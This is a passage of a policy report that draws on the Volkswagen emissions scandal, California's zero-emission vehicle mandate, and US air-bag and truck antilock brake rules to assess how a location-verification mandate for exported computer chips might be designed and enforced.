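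Volkswagen's account of those months suggests that earlier penalties had been too small to worry it. The company says it expected a manageable bill, partly because a US law firm had advised it that regulators had settled similar cases amicably. This explanation is convenient for a company that had not warned its investors, but it is consistent with the size of the earlier settlements.

The actual bill was much larger. Euronews (2025) reported that Volkswagen had paid more than €33 billion in fines and compensation, or about €3,000 for each of the 11 million vehicles. In the United States, the company pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil payments. In May 2025, a German court convicted four former managers of fraud and sentenced two to prison, though all four have appealed.

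Researchers have estimated the harm to health by modeling how the extra pollution spread and how many people breathed it. Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device on US Public Health*, estimated that the affected US cars caused 59 early deaths between 2008 and 2015, with a plausible range of 10 to 150. They estimated that fixing all the cars by the end of 2016 would prevent about 130 more. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Public Health Impact and Economic Costs of Volkswagen’s Lack of Compliance*, estimated 5 to 50 deaths for each year the US cars stayed in use.

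Europe had many more of the affected cars. *Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesel passenger vehicles* (Chossière, 2017) attributed about 1,200 early deaths across Europe to the 2.6 million sold in Germany. That estimate depends on only 21 road measurements from six cars. It also counts all pollution above the European limit as excess, although European law then required cars to meet the limit only in the laboratory. The estimate therefore includes harm from the weak test as well as from the illegal software.

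### Testing on the road

A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests to find defeat devices. Federal rules (eCFR) let the agency test a vehicle under any conditions reasonably likely in normal use. If the EPA selects a design for investigation, the manufacturer must show that it contains no defeat device. Software that recognises one fixed test sequence is much less useful for cheating when the agency can vary the test.

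The European Union made a bigger change by requiring new cars to pass a test on ordinary roads, with portable equipment measuring the exhaust. Officials had known for years that cars emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. They set up a working group on road tests in January 2011, and EU scientists published studies of the options in 2011 and 2013, according to *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1154* (2017). But the test became compulsory only in stages between 2017 and 2019.

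The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) gave carmakers time to adapt. At first, diesel cars could emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. Later they had to meet the 80-milligram limit plus a margin for measurement error, which the Commission reduced in 2023 as evidence about the portable measuring equipment improved. This mandate was also staged, but regulators tightened the test without changing the underlying limit.

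Many companies besides Volkswagen sold diesels that polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. The ICCT's *Reassessing NOx emissions from diesel cars* (2023) examined 1,400 official tests of European diesels certified before the road test existed. About 42 percent showed emissions so extreme that the ICCT thought a prohibited defeat device was almost certainly present.

Whether the carmakers broke the law depends on how "defeat device" is defined. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled against "thermal windows", software that runs part of the exhaust control fully only within a certain range of outside temperatures, in that case 15 to 33°C. Carmakers had defended such software as protection for the engine. An English judge adopted a narrower definition in the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), which concerns claims by about 1.6 million people. She held that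 a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and be intended to make the controls work better during it. On that basis she rejected most of the allegations against five carmakers but upheld a few. She added that under a broader definition she would have found defeat devices in every lead manufacturer's cars. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reported that the claimants' lawyers were considering an appeal.

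Measurements since the road test began are encouraging. Yang, Rushton and Tate, in *Detected or not?*, analysed 359,502 roadside readings of passing cars in four European countries between 2021 and 2023. The newest diesels in good working order emitted so little nitrogen oxide that a widely used roadside instrument could barely detect it. A few faulty cars can still pollute heavily. The European Commission plans to have member states look for them by screening at least 30 percent of their registered vehicles from the roadside.

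The limit for these cars was the same 80 milligrams that had applied to diesels sold just before the road test, so the stricter test probably explains much of the improvement, although Volkswagen's penalties must also have frightened other companies. Before the change, emissions from successive generations of diesel cars had risen for a long time while the limits fell, according to TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025). The limits had forced companies to develop cars that could pass a laboratory test, but those cars were not necessarily clean on the road.

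### Independent checks and reachable firms

A chip mandate would need a check that the chipmaker does not control. The chipmaker would write the firmware and know how officials planned to test it, much as the engine makers did. Having a trusted third party run the location system, as CSET advises, would help, but the third party's servers would still depend on firmware and secret keys that the chipmaker supplied.

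The West Virginia study suggests an additional check, in which inspectors would buy chips through ordinary dealers, move some of them to unauthorised locations, and see whether the system raises an alarm. If the inspectors chose the times and places at random, neither the chipmaker nor the seller could easily tell a test from a real diversion. This would give better evidence than a demonstration with a cooperative owner. Inspectors would still need to hire attackers to try to fool the system, as real smugglers would.

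The dispute over thermal windows suggests that exceptions to chip location rules could be abused. Any location rule has to excuse some missing replies, as the June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act does by allowing time for repairs. A seller that preferred not to know where its chips were could classify long gaps in replies as maintenance. Setting a fixed time limit and requiring the seller to prove the excuse would make this harder.

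These checks would work best against firms that governments can punish. Volkswagen and the engine makers had factories, bank accounts and brands to protect, so regulators could fine them and order repairs years after the offence. A smuggler can work through a front company that closes once the chips have arrived. The deterrent is roughly:

expected penalty = chance of getting caught × penalty the government can actually collect

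Suppose a front company makes $5 million on a shipment and then moves the money abroad. If the government can recover only $100,000, the smuggler keeps $4.9 million, even if detection after the event is certain and the fine is $100 million. For smugglers, the mechanism therefore has to prevent the diversion or reveal it while officials can still act. Later inspections backed by heavy fines could be enough for chip designers, server makers and large cloud companies, which is a good reason to place the legal duties on them. The chance of detection would have to be high, however, because the 1998 penalties did not deter Volkswagen.

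Emissions regulators also benefited because each company used the same software in many vehicles. Tests of two Volkswagens led to the discovery of cheating software in hundreds of thousands of others. With chips, shared firmware mostly helps attackers, and catching one smuggler may reveal nothing about others.

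## California's zero-emission vehicle mandate

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-pollution regulator, ordered large carmakers to start selling cars with no exhaust emissions by 1998. The rule set a quota of 10 percent for 2003, but zero-emission cars did not reach that share of California's new-car sales until 2021, even counting plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine.

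### The 1990 quotas and the batteries of the time

California originally required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2 percent of the cars produced for sale in the state in 1998, 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003 (CARB, *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes*, 2004). *Pushing New Technology into the Market* (McConnell and Leard, 2021) calls the rule technology-forcing because nobody had yet produced such vehicles. This slightly overstates the case, since inventors built electric cars in the nineteenth century, but in 1990 no large carmaker sold one that could compete with a petrol car.

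The mandate was formally a performance standard, because CARB required zero emissions without specifying a technology. The federal limits of 1970 had let carmakers keep the piston engine and clean its exhaust, but a limit of zero ruled that out. *Public policy, industrial innovation, and the zero-emission vehicle* (Eisler, 2021) points out that the most practical zero-emission vehicle of the day was the all-battery car. A performance standard can therefore work much like a design standard if it is strict enough to leave only one candidate.

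The battery was the weak point because it wore out long before the motor did. At CARB's hearings in 1990, the battery expert Andrew Wortman cited a Department of Energy study of cars with standard lead-acid batteries. According to Eisler, the study indicated that owners would have to replace the battery pack every 15 months, at $3,000 to $4,000 a time. That is $2,400 to $3,200 a year, several times what a typical American driver then spent on petrol.

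General Motors (GM) gave CARB one encouraging sign when it showed a fast electric prototype, the Impact, in January 1990 and said in April that it intended to produce the car. As with California's exhaust devices in 1964, a company made a requirement more likely by demonstrating the technology.

### Four retreats in eight years

CARB changed the rule repeatedly, and each change before 2012 made the near-term quota easier to meet. The main versions were:

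| Decision | What carmakers had to do |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 2 percent in 1998, 5 percent in 2001, 10 percent in 2003 |
| 1996 | Nothing until 2003, then 10 percent |
| 1998 | 10 percent in 2003, but very clean petrol cars could supply 6 of the 10 points |
| 2001 | 10 percent in 2003, with only 2 points from pure zero-emission cars |
| 2003 | Start in 2005, with the option of building a few hundred fuel-cell cars instead |
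| 2012 | Credits worth 4.5 percent of sales in 2018, rising to 22 percent in 2025 |
| 2022 | 35 percent of sales in 2026, rising to 100 percent in 2035 |

In 1996 CARB dropped the early quotas after a panel of battery experts reported that advanced batteries would not be ready in time. In return, the seven largest carmakers agreed to put up to 3,750 electric cars on the road as a demonstration.

In June 2000, a second panel judged in *Advanced Batteries for Electric Vehicles* (Anderman, Kalhammer and MacArthur, 2000) that several firms could supply nickel-metal hydride batteries by 2003 and that these would take a typical electric car 75 to 100 miles. But the packs would be expensive. Each would cost the carmaker about $9,500 to $13,000 at the 10,000 to 20,000 packs a year that the rule would require, and still $7,000 to $9,000 at more than 100,000 packs a year. Lithium-ion batteries, the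 kind in most of today's electric cars, did not yet last long enough.

These figures count against the idea that a mandate can make a technology cheap by forcing firms to produce a lot of it. Production would have to rise at least fivefold to cut the battery's cost by about 30 percent. Even then, it would be too expensive for most buyers, and the large fall in price required a different battery.

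The California Air Resources Board (CARB) kept the mandate despite concerns about demand, cost and the lack of cars on sale, but told its staff to propose changes, according to its *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions*. The state also began to offer rebates of up to $9,000. By October 2001, CARB had halved the required share of purely zero-emission vehicles from 4 percent to 2 percent, though WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001) reported that this might still not satisfy the companies. CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026) puts the new requirement at between 4,450 and 15,450 vehicles, whereas 10 percent of a market of around 1.5 million cars would have been 150,000.

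GM, DaimlerChrysler and a group of dealers sued in federal court in early 2002 over the 2001 version of the mandate. CARB had added credits for hybrids to make compliance easier, but the credits depended partly on how little fuel the cars used. The companies challenged them by arguing that only the federal government may regulate fuel economy. In June 2002 a judge blocked the rule for the 2003 and 2004 models.

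In 2003, CARB removed the references to fuel economy and moved the start to 2005, and the companies dropped their suits. The new version also let the large carmakers comply by building a total of about 250 hydrogen fuel-cell cars by 2008. CARB expected hydrogen to succeed where batteries had failed, but in the second quarter of 2026, Californians bought 75,597 battery cars and 81 hydrogen ones (California Energy Commission, 2026).

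### How one firm pays another to comply

A carmaker earns credits for each zero-emission car it sells. One that falls short can buy credits from another with a surplus, so it does not have to build the cars itself.

Suppose the quota is 10 percent of sales, each electric car earns one credit, and two carmakers sell in the state. Firm A sells 100,000 trucks and petrol cars, so it needs 10,000 credits. It has no electric model and would lose $10,000 on each one it built, or $100 million in all. Firm B sells 20,000 cars, all electric, so it earns 20,000 credits and needs only 2,000. If A buys 10,000 credits from B at $4,000 each, it spends $40 million, which is $60 million less than it would lose by building the cars. Both firms then comply, with A paying its competitor to develop the technology. The payment gives B $2,000 for every car it sold, on top of the sale price.

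In the real programme, a credit was not the same thing as a car. Under the 2012 rule, a battery car earned:

credits = 0.5 + (0.01 × range in miles), up to a maximum of 4

A car with a range of 250 miles on the official city test earned three credits. If all of a carmaker's electric cars had that range, they needed to make up only about 7.3 percent of its sales to meet the 2025 quota of 22 percent. The credit system rewarded better batteries, but it also made the quota sound about three times as strict as it was.

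Credit trading suits air pollution because the harm depends on total emissions, so it matters little which company sells the clean cars. It would suit chip security badly because a smuggler needs only chips that lack the mechanism, and another company's well-protected chips do not offset those.

### The 2012 and 2022 rules

By 2012 several carmakers were selling electric cars with lithium-ion batteries, and CARB began to tighten the rule again. The 2012 version, part of a package called Advanced Clean Cars, raised the quota by 2.5 percentage points a year from 2018. The programme's long-term aim was 1.5 million zero-emission vehicles in the state by 2025, according to *California*, a history of the programme on TransportPolicy.net.

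The 2022 version was far stricter, requiring 35 percent of new cars to be zero-emission in model year 2026, 68 percent in 2030 and 100 percent in 2035, although plug-in hybrids could supply up to a fifth of the quota. Twelve other states had adopted it by April 2026, according to Alston & Bird's *California Clean Vehicles Rules* (2026).

Sales were some way below what the 2022 rule would have required. Electrek's *ZEVs capture record 29.1% of California's new car market in Q3* (2025) reported that zero-emission cars, including plug-in hybrids, took a record 29.1 percent of the state's new car sales in the third quarter of 2025. Buyers were hurrying to use a $7,500 federal tax credit that expired on 30 September. In the second quarter of 2026, when rising petrol prices were helping electric sales, the share was 19.1 percent, a little over half of the rule's requirement for the 2026 model year.

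### Congress withdraws California's permission

Federal law normally stops states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but California can do so if the EPA grants it a waiver. This kind of waiver allows a state to regulate, unlike the waivers that excuse a company from a deadline.

The EPA gave permission for the 2022 rule in December 2024. In May 2025, after GM, Toyota and other carmakers lobbied for relief, Congress voted to cancel that permission. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate repeal a federal agency's rule by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. President Trump signed the measure on 12 June 2025, along with two others that cancelled California's permissions for truck standards.

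California and ten other states sued the same day. The Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States* summarises their main argument: the Act covers only rules of general application, and a permission for one state is an order. Congress's auditors and the Senate's parliamentarian had concluded that the Act did not apply to these permissions. The federal government asked the court to dismiss the case, and Judge Haywood Gilliam heard argument in February 2026. According to California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*, he suggested that California's argument was legally untested, but also that there had been "some irregularity" in how Congress acted. The case was still pending in autumn 2026.

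In June 2026 the EPA also sent Congress four older permissions, one dating from 2009, and in July it sent two more (*California v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026). If Congress cancelled them all, California could lose all power to regulate exhaust. On 2 September Judge Beryl Howell blocked the first four referrals and told the EPA to restore the earlier position (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). The agency said it was considering an appeal, according to DieselNet, and a week after the ruling California asked for a similar order on the other two.

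Howell's ruling helps California, but it doesn't decide whether the 2022 rule survives. She stopped an agency before Congress had voted, whereas Gilliam would have to undo measures that Congress has passed and the president has signed, which courts are usually much more reluctant to do.

For now, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) does not enforce the 2022 quotas. Its *CARB approves permanent adoption of Emergency Vehicle Emissions Regulation* (2026) confirms that the earlier standards remain in place and that carmakers may follow the 2022 rule voluntarily. CARB has kept the right to enforce that rule if a court revives it, so a company that ignores it takes some risk. Two oil-industry associations, WSPA and AFPM, object that CARB is extending the older zero-emission quotas past their expiration date. The dispute may make little difference to sales, because carmakers as a group already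 sell more electric cars in California than the 22 percent credit quota would require.

Washington, Vermont and Oregon have taken steps to stop enforcing one or more of the California rules they had copied. CARB is planning a successor for the 2030s called Drive Forward, but Alston & Bird does not expect the agency to propose specific obligations for several years.

### Did the mandate cause the progress?

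Collantes and Sperling noted in *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (2008) that some people considered the rule a policy failure while others credited it with a revolution in clean cars. The sceptics had the stronger case for the rule's first 15 years or so.

Dixon, Porche and Kulick (2002), in *Driving Emissions to Zero*, a cost-benefit study for RAND, found that California could meet federal air-quality standards without a zero-emission fleet and that cheaper ways to clean the air appeared to be available. They advised the state to abolish the quota and tighten its ordinary emission limits, leaving companies to choose the technology. This was good advice for reducing smog, but it fits less well with the programme's later aim of cutting greenhouse gases, because no exhaust filter removes carbon dioxide from a petrol car at a reasonable cost. Researchers studying a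 technology-forcing rule can weigh only the benefits they have in mind at the time, which in 2002 were mostly improvements in local air quality.

The Public Policy Institute of California (2007) was nearly as critical, finding that after 17 years the mandate had done little to make private firms improve the cost or performance of battery-electric technology. But the programme had helped put thousands of extremely clean cars on the road by means its creators never intended. Most were petrol cars that CARB had accepted as partial substitutes. Carmakers would have had less reason to offer them without the strict original target.

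Later studies are more favourable to the mandate. *Exploring car manufacturers' responses to technology-forcing regulation* (Wesseling, Farla and Hekkert, 2015) used patent and sales data from 1990 to 2013 to track how carmakers divided their effort between innovation and politics. Some fought the rule or tried to slow it down, while others tried to shape it or supported it. Over time the companies did less to defend their existing business and more to develop the new one. This is good evidence about their behaviour, but by 2013 they also faced higher fuel prices, stricter rules elsewhere and a successful electric competitor, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to California's mandate.

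*Using patents and prototypes for preliminary evaluation of technology-forcing policies* (Sierzchula and Nemet, 2015) uses the mandate to examine how governments could judge such a policy before any product reaches the market. Patents and prototypes are useful early signs that firms are spending money on the problem, but they are poor evidence that the result will sell. GM developed its Impact prototype into the EV1, leased about 1,100 of the cars, and then took them back and crushed most of them.

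Rozendaal and Vollebergh's *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* offers the strongest support for the rival explanation that broad standards, rather than California's quota, drove innovation in electric cars. They compared patents by car firms from 2000 to 2016 and found that standards for fuel economy and greenhouse gases reliably increased patenting for electric and fuel-cell cars. Fuel taxes also played a role. Regulation does seem to have pushed companies towards electric cars, but the study did not measure the effect of California's quota, and a government might have got much of the same innovation without requiring zero-emission cars.

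Firms that the rule did not cover did much to develop the lithium-ion battery used in electric cars. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991 for portable electronics, and makers of phones and laptops paid for years of improvement before the batteries were good enough for cars. Similarly, Toyota launched the Prius hybrid in 1997 in Japan, where California's quota did not apply, though its engineers had also been working on electric cars for California.

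The mandate's clearest contribution was to provide money for Tesla, then a new company. Tesla made more than $500 million in the years after 2009 by selling credits to other manufacturers, with Fiat Chrysler among the main buyers, according to the news site Capital & Main. In early 2013 it reported its first quarterly profit, of about $11 million, but it would have made a loss without the roughly $68 million of credits it sold that quarter. Tesla had also received a $465 million federal loan, and its customers received tax credits, so nobody can show that it would have failed without the mandate. But the mandate clearly helped Tesla survive long enough to threaten the established companies, and that threat may have done more than the mandate itself to make them build electric cars.

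Sales figures don't isolate the quota's effect either. Battery and fuel-cell cars made up 16.6 percent of new sales in California in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.8 percent for electric cars nationally. But California also has rebates, more than 216,000 public and shared charging ports, and many well-paid buyers who care about the environment. The record quarter of 2025 came just after Congress cancelled permission for the 2022 rule, so the tax credit evidently affected short-term sales more than the quota did. The quota would affect sales more slowly, by influencing which models companies decided to develop years earlier.

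The mandate probably brought electric cars forward by some years, mostly by supporting Tesla and sustaining research groups at the big carmakers. It did not produce the battery that made electric cars practical. The catalytic converter was different because carmakers and their suppliers could solve most of the remaining problems themselves.

### The effect of moving the deadline

Defenders of the mandate blame its early failure on the officials who weakened it. The Los Angeles Times' *Will California's second zero-emissions car mandate avoid the failures of the first?* (2022), an opinion article, calls the 1990 plan "a model of moderation" and says industry opposition and officials' lack of fortitude ended it. The companies did lobby hard, but the battery panel's figures suggest that if CARB had held firm, most carmakers would have either failed to comply or lost heavily on every electric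 car. The political reaction might then have ended the programme for good.

CARB revised the mandate but, according to its fact sheet, never changed the underlying goal. The rule was still in place when lithium-ion batteries became good enough, so CARB could raise the quotas within an existing programme, with trained staff and a working market in credits, instead of having to win the argument for a mandate again.

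The decisions of 1996, 1998, 2001 and 2003 made the mandate less credible, because a carmaker could reasonably conclude from them that lobbying and lawsuits cost less than developing batteries. Each delay did the most harm to companies that had prepared in good faith, much as the D.C. Circuit had feared in 1973 that a delay would harm Ford. Credits reduce this problem because firms that move early can sell them to firms that wait, but every cut in the quota also reduces demand for credits. The 2025 congressional vote gave carmakers another reason to rely on lobbying, since this time they did not need to persuade CARB.

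A chip mandate could copy the independent battery panel, which gave CARB an assessment of the technology that did not come from carmakers. But it could not follow California's timetable, which ran 18 years late. California could still enforce its mandate after that delay because carmakers would still be selling cars there. A chip mandate delayed nearly as long could miss Ansari's window for enforcement.

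## Air bags and truck antilock brakes

A safety device that works badly can hurt the people it is meant to protect, whereas a battery that was too expensive mostly cost carmakers money. In the early 1970s the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers to install what amounted to air bags, and truck makers to install brakes that would not lock, while engineers were still developing both. Manufacturers challenged both rules in court. Air bags did not become compulsory until 1997. Antilock brakes were in effect compulsory on new trucks from 1975 until a court struck down the requirement in 1978, and became compulsory again in 1997.

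NHTSA acted under a 1966 law that requires every vehicle safety standard to be "practicable", meet a need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". The deciding issue in the air-bag case was whether the agency's test was objective, and in the truck case it was whether the standard was practicable.

### The passive-restraint rule

At the time, only about 20 to 30 percent of Americans used lap belts, and only 1 to 5 percent used a lap belt with a shoulder strap. NHTSA therefore wanted a passive restraint, which protects people without their having to do anything. The obvious candidate was the air bag. A sensor detects the crash and releases gas into a bag, which cushions the occupant and then deflates, all in less than half a second.

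The rule was formally a performance standard that limited the injuries a test dummy could register in crashes, including one into a fixed barrier at 30 mph. Carmakers could comply with seat belts alone until August 1975, but from August 1973 those belts needed an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until people in the front had buckled up. After August 1975 every seat needed passive protection.

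Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers sued, arguing that NHTSA could require only devices that were ready to install. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit rejected that argument in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). A House committee had turned down an industry proposal to tie safety standards to the manufacturers' own pace of innovation. The court said that NHTSA could not demand the impossible or put a company out of business, but could make companies spend more on safety technology than they otherwise would. It added that the agency should consider postponing, changing or abandoning the requirement if a device still needed work as the deadline approached.

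The court was optimistic about air bags. It noted that General Motors (GM), which had not sued, planned to put passive protection in all its 1975 cars. Eaton, a supplier, expected to solve the danger to a child standing near the dashboard "in the near future". But GM sold only about 10,000 cars with air bags in the mid-1970s, and the danger to children lasted for decades. Eaton's prediction deserved less weight than the converter suppliers' warnings to the EPA, because Eaton had an interest in sounding confident, while the converter suppliers reported problems against their own interest.

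### The test dummy

The carmakers won instead because NHTSA had not properly specified the dummy. Its neck could be anywhere from very stiff to very flexible, which changed the forces measured on its head. Two dummies that met the specification could also record very different chest decelerations. A car might therefore pass with the manufacturer's dummy and fail with the government's.

The engineering society that wrote the specification had intended it for research, and its own subcommittee said to treat it only as a guide. NHTSA admitted that the specification was incomplete but called it the best available. It promised not to penalise a company if the dummies had caused a difference in results. The court called this assurance "illusory", because officials would have to judge what had caused each difference.

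The court said that an objective test must give identical results under identical conditions, follow a rational procedure, and rely on instruments rather than opinions. It held that NHTSA could require carmakers to invent a safety device, but not to invent the test for it at the same time. The court sent the rule back and told the agency to delay the deadline until a reasonable time after it had specified a better dummy.

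Judge William Miller dissented on this point. He thought "objective" meant only "measurable", and that NHTSA could make the industry develop the test as well as the device. He warned that the ruling would postpone air bags indefinitely. He was right to expect a long delay, but his solution would have let companies influence how strictly the government judged them.

The objectivity requirement comes from the 1966 law, so it would not bind the Commerce Department if it regulated chips, but the practical problem would be the same because an engineer cannot design a product to pass a test whose result depends on who runs it. A regulator could write a repeatable test for location pings by placing a chip at a known distance from a server and checking that a valid reply arrives within a set number of milliseconds. It could not yet write a repeatable test for a tamper-resistant enclosure, since the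 result would depend on the skill of the attackers.

Repeatability makes a test easier to cheat. The truck-engine makers and Volkswagen cheated by recognising a test that never changed. Unannounced tests would reduce the conflict between repeatability and preventing cheating, provided the regulator published the pass mark and the range of possible conditions.

### The long road to compulsory air bags

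After the ruling, NHTSA told Senator Warren Magnuson that the dummy had become its main focus. But a better dummy could not save the 1972 rule, which "foundered both in the courts and in Congress", according to a later ruling, *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*. Drivers hated the interlock, and in 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring it. In June 1976 the transportation secretary was still proposing to extend the existing choice of restraints for another year, according to a press release held by the Ford Library.

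A new passive-restraint rule followed in 1977, but the Reagan administration cancelled it in 1981. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that NHTSA should have considered requiring air bags alone. The agency then phased in passive restraints starting with 1987 models, though carmakers could use automatic seat belts instead of air bags. Congress later required air bags for both front seats of new cars starting in September 1997, 22 years after the August 1975 deadline in the rule that Chrysler had challenged.

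By then, air bags had killed a number of children and small adults who were sitting too close to them, although they had saved many more people. In 1998 Congress ordered NHTSA to reduce this risk. The agency's new rule added several dummies of other sizes to the existing one, which represented an average-sized man. Even if the original test had been perfectly repeatable, it could have missed the danger to a child. A chip test could have a similar gap if officials tried the mechanism only in large, well-run data centers.

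### The 1975 truck-brake standard

When a truck brakes too hard, its wheels can lock, meaning they stop turning while the truck is still moving. The tyres then slide and lose most of their sideways grip. If the front wheels lock, the driver cannot steer. If the tractor's rear wheels lock, the tractor and trailer can fold together, which is called jackknifing. An antilock system measures how fast each wheel is turning. When a wheel begins to lock, a computer briefly releases the brake so the tyre can grip again.

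NHTSA's air-brake rule, Standard 121, took effect for new trucks in March 1975. It required trucks to stop within a set distance without leaving a 12-foot lane or locking their wheels for more than a moment. The standard did not explicitly require antilock systems, but manufacturers could not meet it without them.

The required stopping distances were also much shorter than many trucks could manage, so manufacturers fitted stronger front brakes. These are more likely to lock the wheels if the antilock system fails, which made that system more important. NHTSA's first proposal, in 1970, allowed 217 feet for a stop from 60 mph. By 1976 the agency had raised the limit in steps to 293 feet, partly so that manufacturers could weaken the front brakes again.

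NHTSA had reason to think the technology was ready. Some cars and aircraft already had antilock systems, and some trucks could easily stop within the required distances. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the critical problems began with mass production. One manufacturer had to introduce 40,000 new part numbers. Radio interference could make the brakes fail without warning. Some warning lamps stayed dark when the system was broken, while others flashed continuously until drivers or fleet managers disconnected them. Greyhound disconnected the antilock systems on its new buses when they arrived.

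The trucking company Consolidated Freightways checked some of its trailers and found that 65 percent of the antilock devices malfunctioned. A second check, in March 1976, found that 48 percent malfunctioned. In GM's own spot check, 59 percent of the systems did not work. These samples were small, and trucking companies had reason to emphasise the failures because the system added $1,200 to $1,500 to the price of a truck. But manufacturers had also reported eight safety-related defects to NHTSA and begun recalls.

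NHTSA suspended the standard for buses for a year and kept revising it for trucks. Commercial Motor's *Chaos in USA* reported in February 1976 that manufacturers had been building vehicles without antilock systems for a time and were now unsure what they should do.

### *Paccar v. NHTSA*

The truck maker Paccar and two trade associations challenged the standard in court. In April 1978 the Ninth Circuit agreed with NHTSA that trucks needed better brakes, but held that unforeseen problems with the new systems had made the standard unreasonable and impracticable when it took effect. The agency had relied on manufacturers' testimony, the absence of accidents blamed on antilock systems, and tests of three tractor-trailers in the summer of 1975. More than a year after the standard took effect, the agency had done no compliance testing.

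The court said NHTSA had to make reasonably sure that its rules did not make the roads more dangerous. It struck down the limits on stopping distance from 60 mph, which had made antilock systems necessary, until the agency had better evidence from vehicles in use. Levin (1978), in *FMVSS Interpretation*, explained to a trailer manufacturer on NHTSA's behalf that other parts of the standard survived.

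The court also faulted the road test, which it considered objective but not practicable. NHTSA described the test surface by its "skid number", a measure of friction, but the friction of a real road changes with time and use. A manufacturer could be confident of passing only if it tested its trucks on a more slippery road than the standard specified. NHTSA later incorrectly summarised the ruling as a finding that the test was not objective.

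A simple calculation shows how a safety device can add danger:

average risk = (share working × risk when working) + (share broken × risk when broken)

What happens when a device fails can matter as much as how often it fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old truck has a risk of 100. A new truck has a risk of 80 when its antilock system works, but 130 when the system is broken, because of its stronger front brakes. If half the systems are broken, the new trucks' average risk is 105, which is higher than the old truck's. If a new truck with a broken system were instead no more dangerous than an old truck, the average would be 90, even with half the systems still broken.

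Chip designers face a harder version of this choice. If a chip keeps running when its off-switch breaks, a smuggler has a reason to break the switch. If the chip shuts down instead, a fault alone can stop a hospital's computers or a company's whole data center. Location verification avoids the problem because a chip that fails to reply can keep working while somebody investigates. Greyhound's decision suggests that even honest owners will disable a security feature if they think it endangers their business.

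### The 1995 antilock rule

In 1991 Congress told NHTSA to look again at truck brakes, and the agency issued a new rule in March 1995. The rule required antilock systems on new truck tractors from March 1997, on trailers and other air-braked trucks and buses from March 1998, and on heavy vehicles with hydraulic brakes from March 1999.

NHTSA had much better evidence this time. *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995) reports that the agency followed 200 tractors and 50 trailers with antilock systems between 1988 and 1993, along with similar vehicles without them. The tractors covered almost 40 million miles in the two years of the reliability study. They had 421 antilock problems that owners could attribute to normal use, but only one reduced a truck's ordinary braking. The new systems did not need the aggressive brakes of the 1970s, so a truck whose antilock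 system failed almost always still braked like a truck without one.

The systems were still far from perfect. Nineteen major components failed on the tractors. NHTSA said this was within the range of 4 to 20 that it had predicted from European experience, but the European failure rate it quoted implies only about five to ten. There were also 290 false warnings on 88 of the 200 tractors, though two tractors accounted for 66 of them. Maintenance also made a large difference. At the end of the programme, the systems still worked on 97 percent of the original tractors in fleets that maintained them, but on only a third in fleets that had stopped.

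The agency also moved the rule closer to a design standard. It required an antilock system directly and defined what the system must do, because proving good braking in all conditions would have taken a long series of expensive tests. The agency added one road test for tractors, in which the driver brakes fully on a slippery curve and the tractor must stay in its lane.

The new test adjusts for changes in the road surface. The tester first finds the highest speed at which the tractor can take the curve, then runs the braking test at 75 percent of that speed or at 30 mph, whichever is lower. If the tractor can manage 36 mph, the test speed is 27 mph. If the road is more slippery and the tractor can manage only 32 mph, the test speed falls to 24 mph, so the test remains about equally difficult.

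The 1995 rule was much less technology-forcing than the 1975 standard. European countries had required antilock systems on new designs of heavy truck since 1991, and six of the seven major American manufacturers had already announced them as standard on at least some models. The American Trucking Associations still wanted more time, and UPS complained that 40 percent of a sample of its new trucks arrived with the antilock warning lamp on. NHTSA replied that UPS had not explained the causes and that many such faults needed only a simple adjustment.

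### How many crashes the brakes prevented

*The Effectiveness of ABS in Heavy Truck Tractors and Trailers* (Allen, 2010), NHTSA's later evaluation, used crash data from seven states to compare tractors built before and after the mandate. For each group, Allen compared crashes that antilock brakes might affect with crashes where they should make no difference, such as when another vehicle hits the truck from behind. After adjusting for tractor age, he estimated that antilock brakes prevented 6 percent of the crashes they could affect, or 3 percent of all crashes involving tractor-trailers.

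This was about a third of the 8.86 percent that NHTSA had forecast in 1995. Engineers had produced the forecast by rereading reports on German crashes involving 182 heavy vehicles and judging which crashes antilock brakes would have prevented. Allen found that fatal crashes fell by only 2 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Jackknifing fell sharply, but on fast roads tractors with antilock brakes were more often involved in fatal crashes where they hit the vehicle ahead.

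The true effect could be somewhat larger, because some older tractors already had antilock brakes and some newer ones had faulty systems. A 2004 inspection found faults in 4 percent of newer tractors. But in North Carolina and Ohio the relevant crashes had been falling steadily since well before the mandate, which suggests that other improvements caused some of the reduction.

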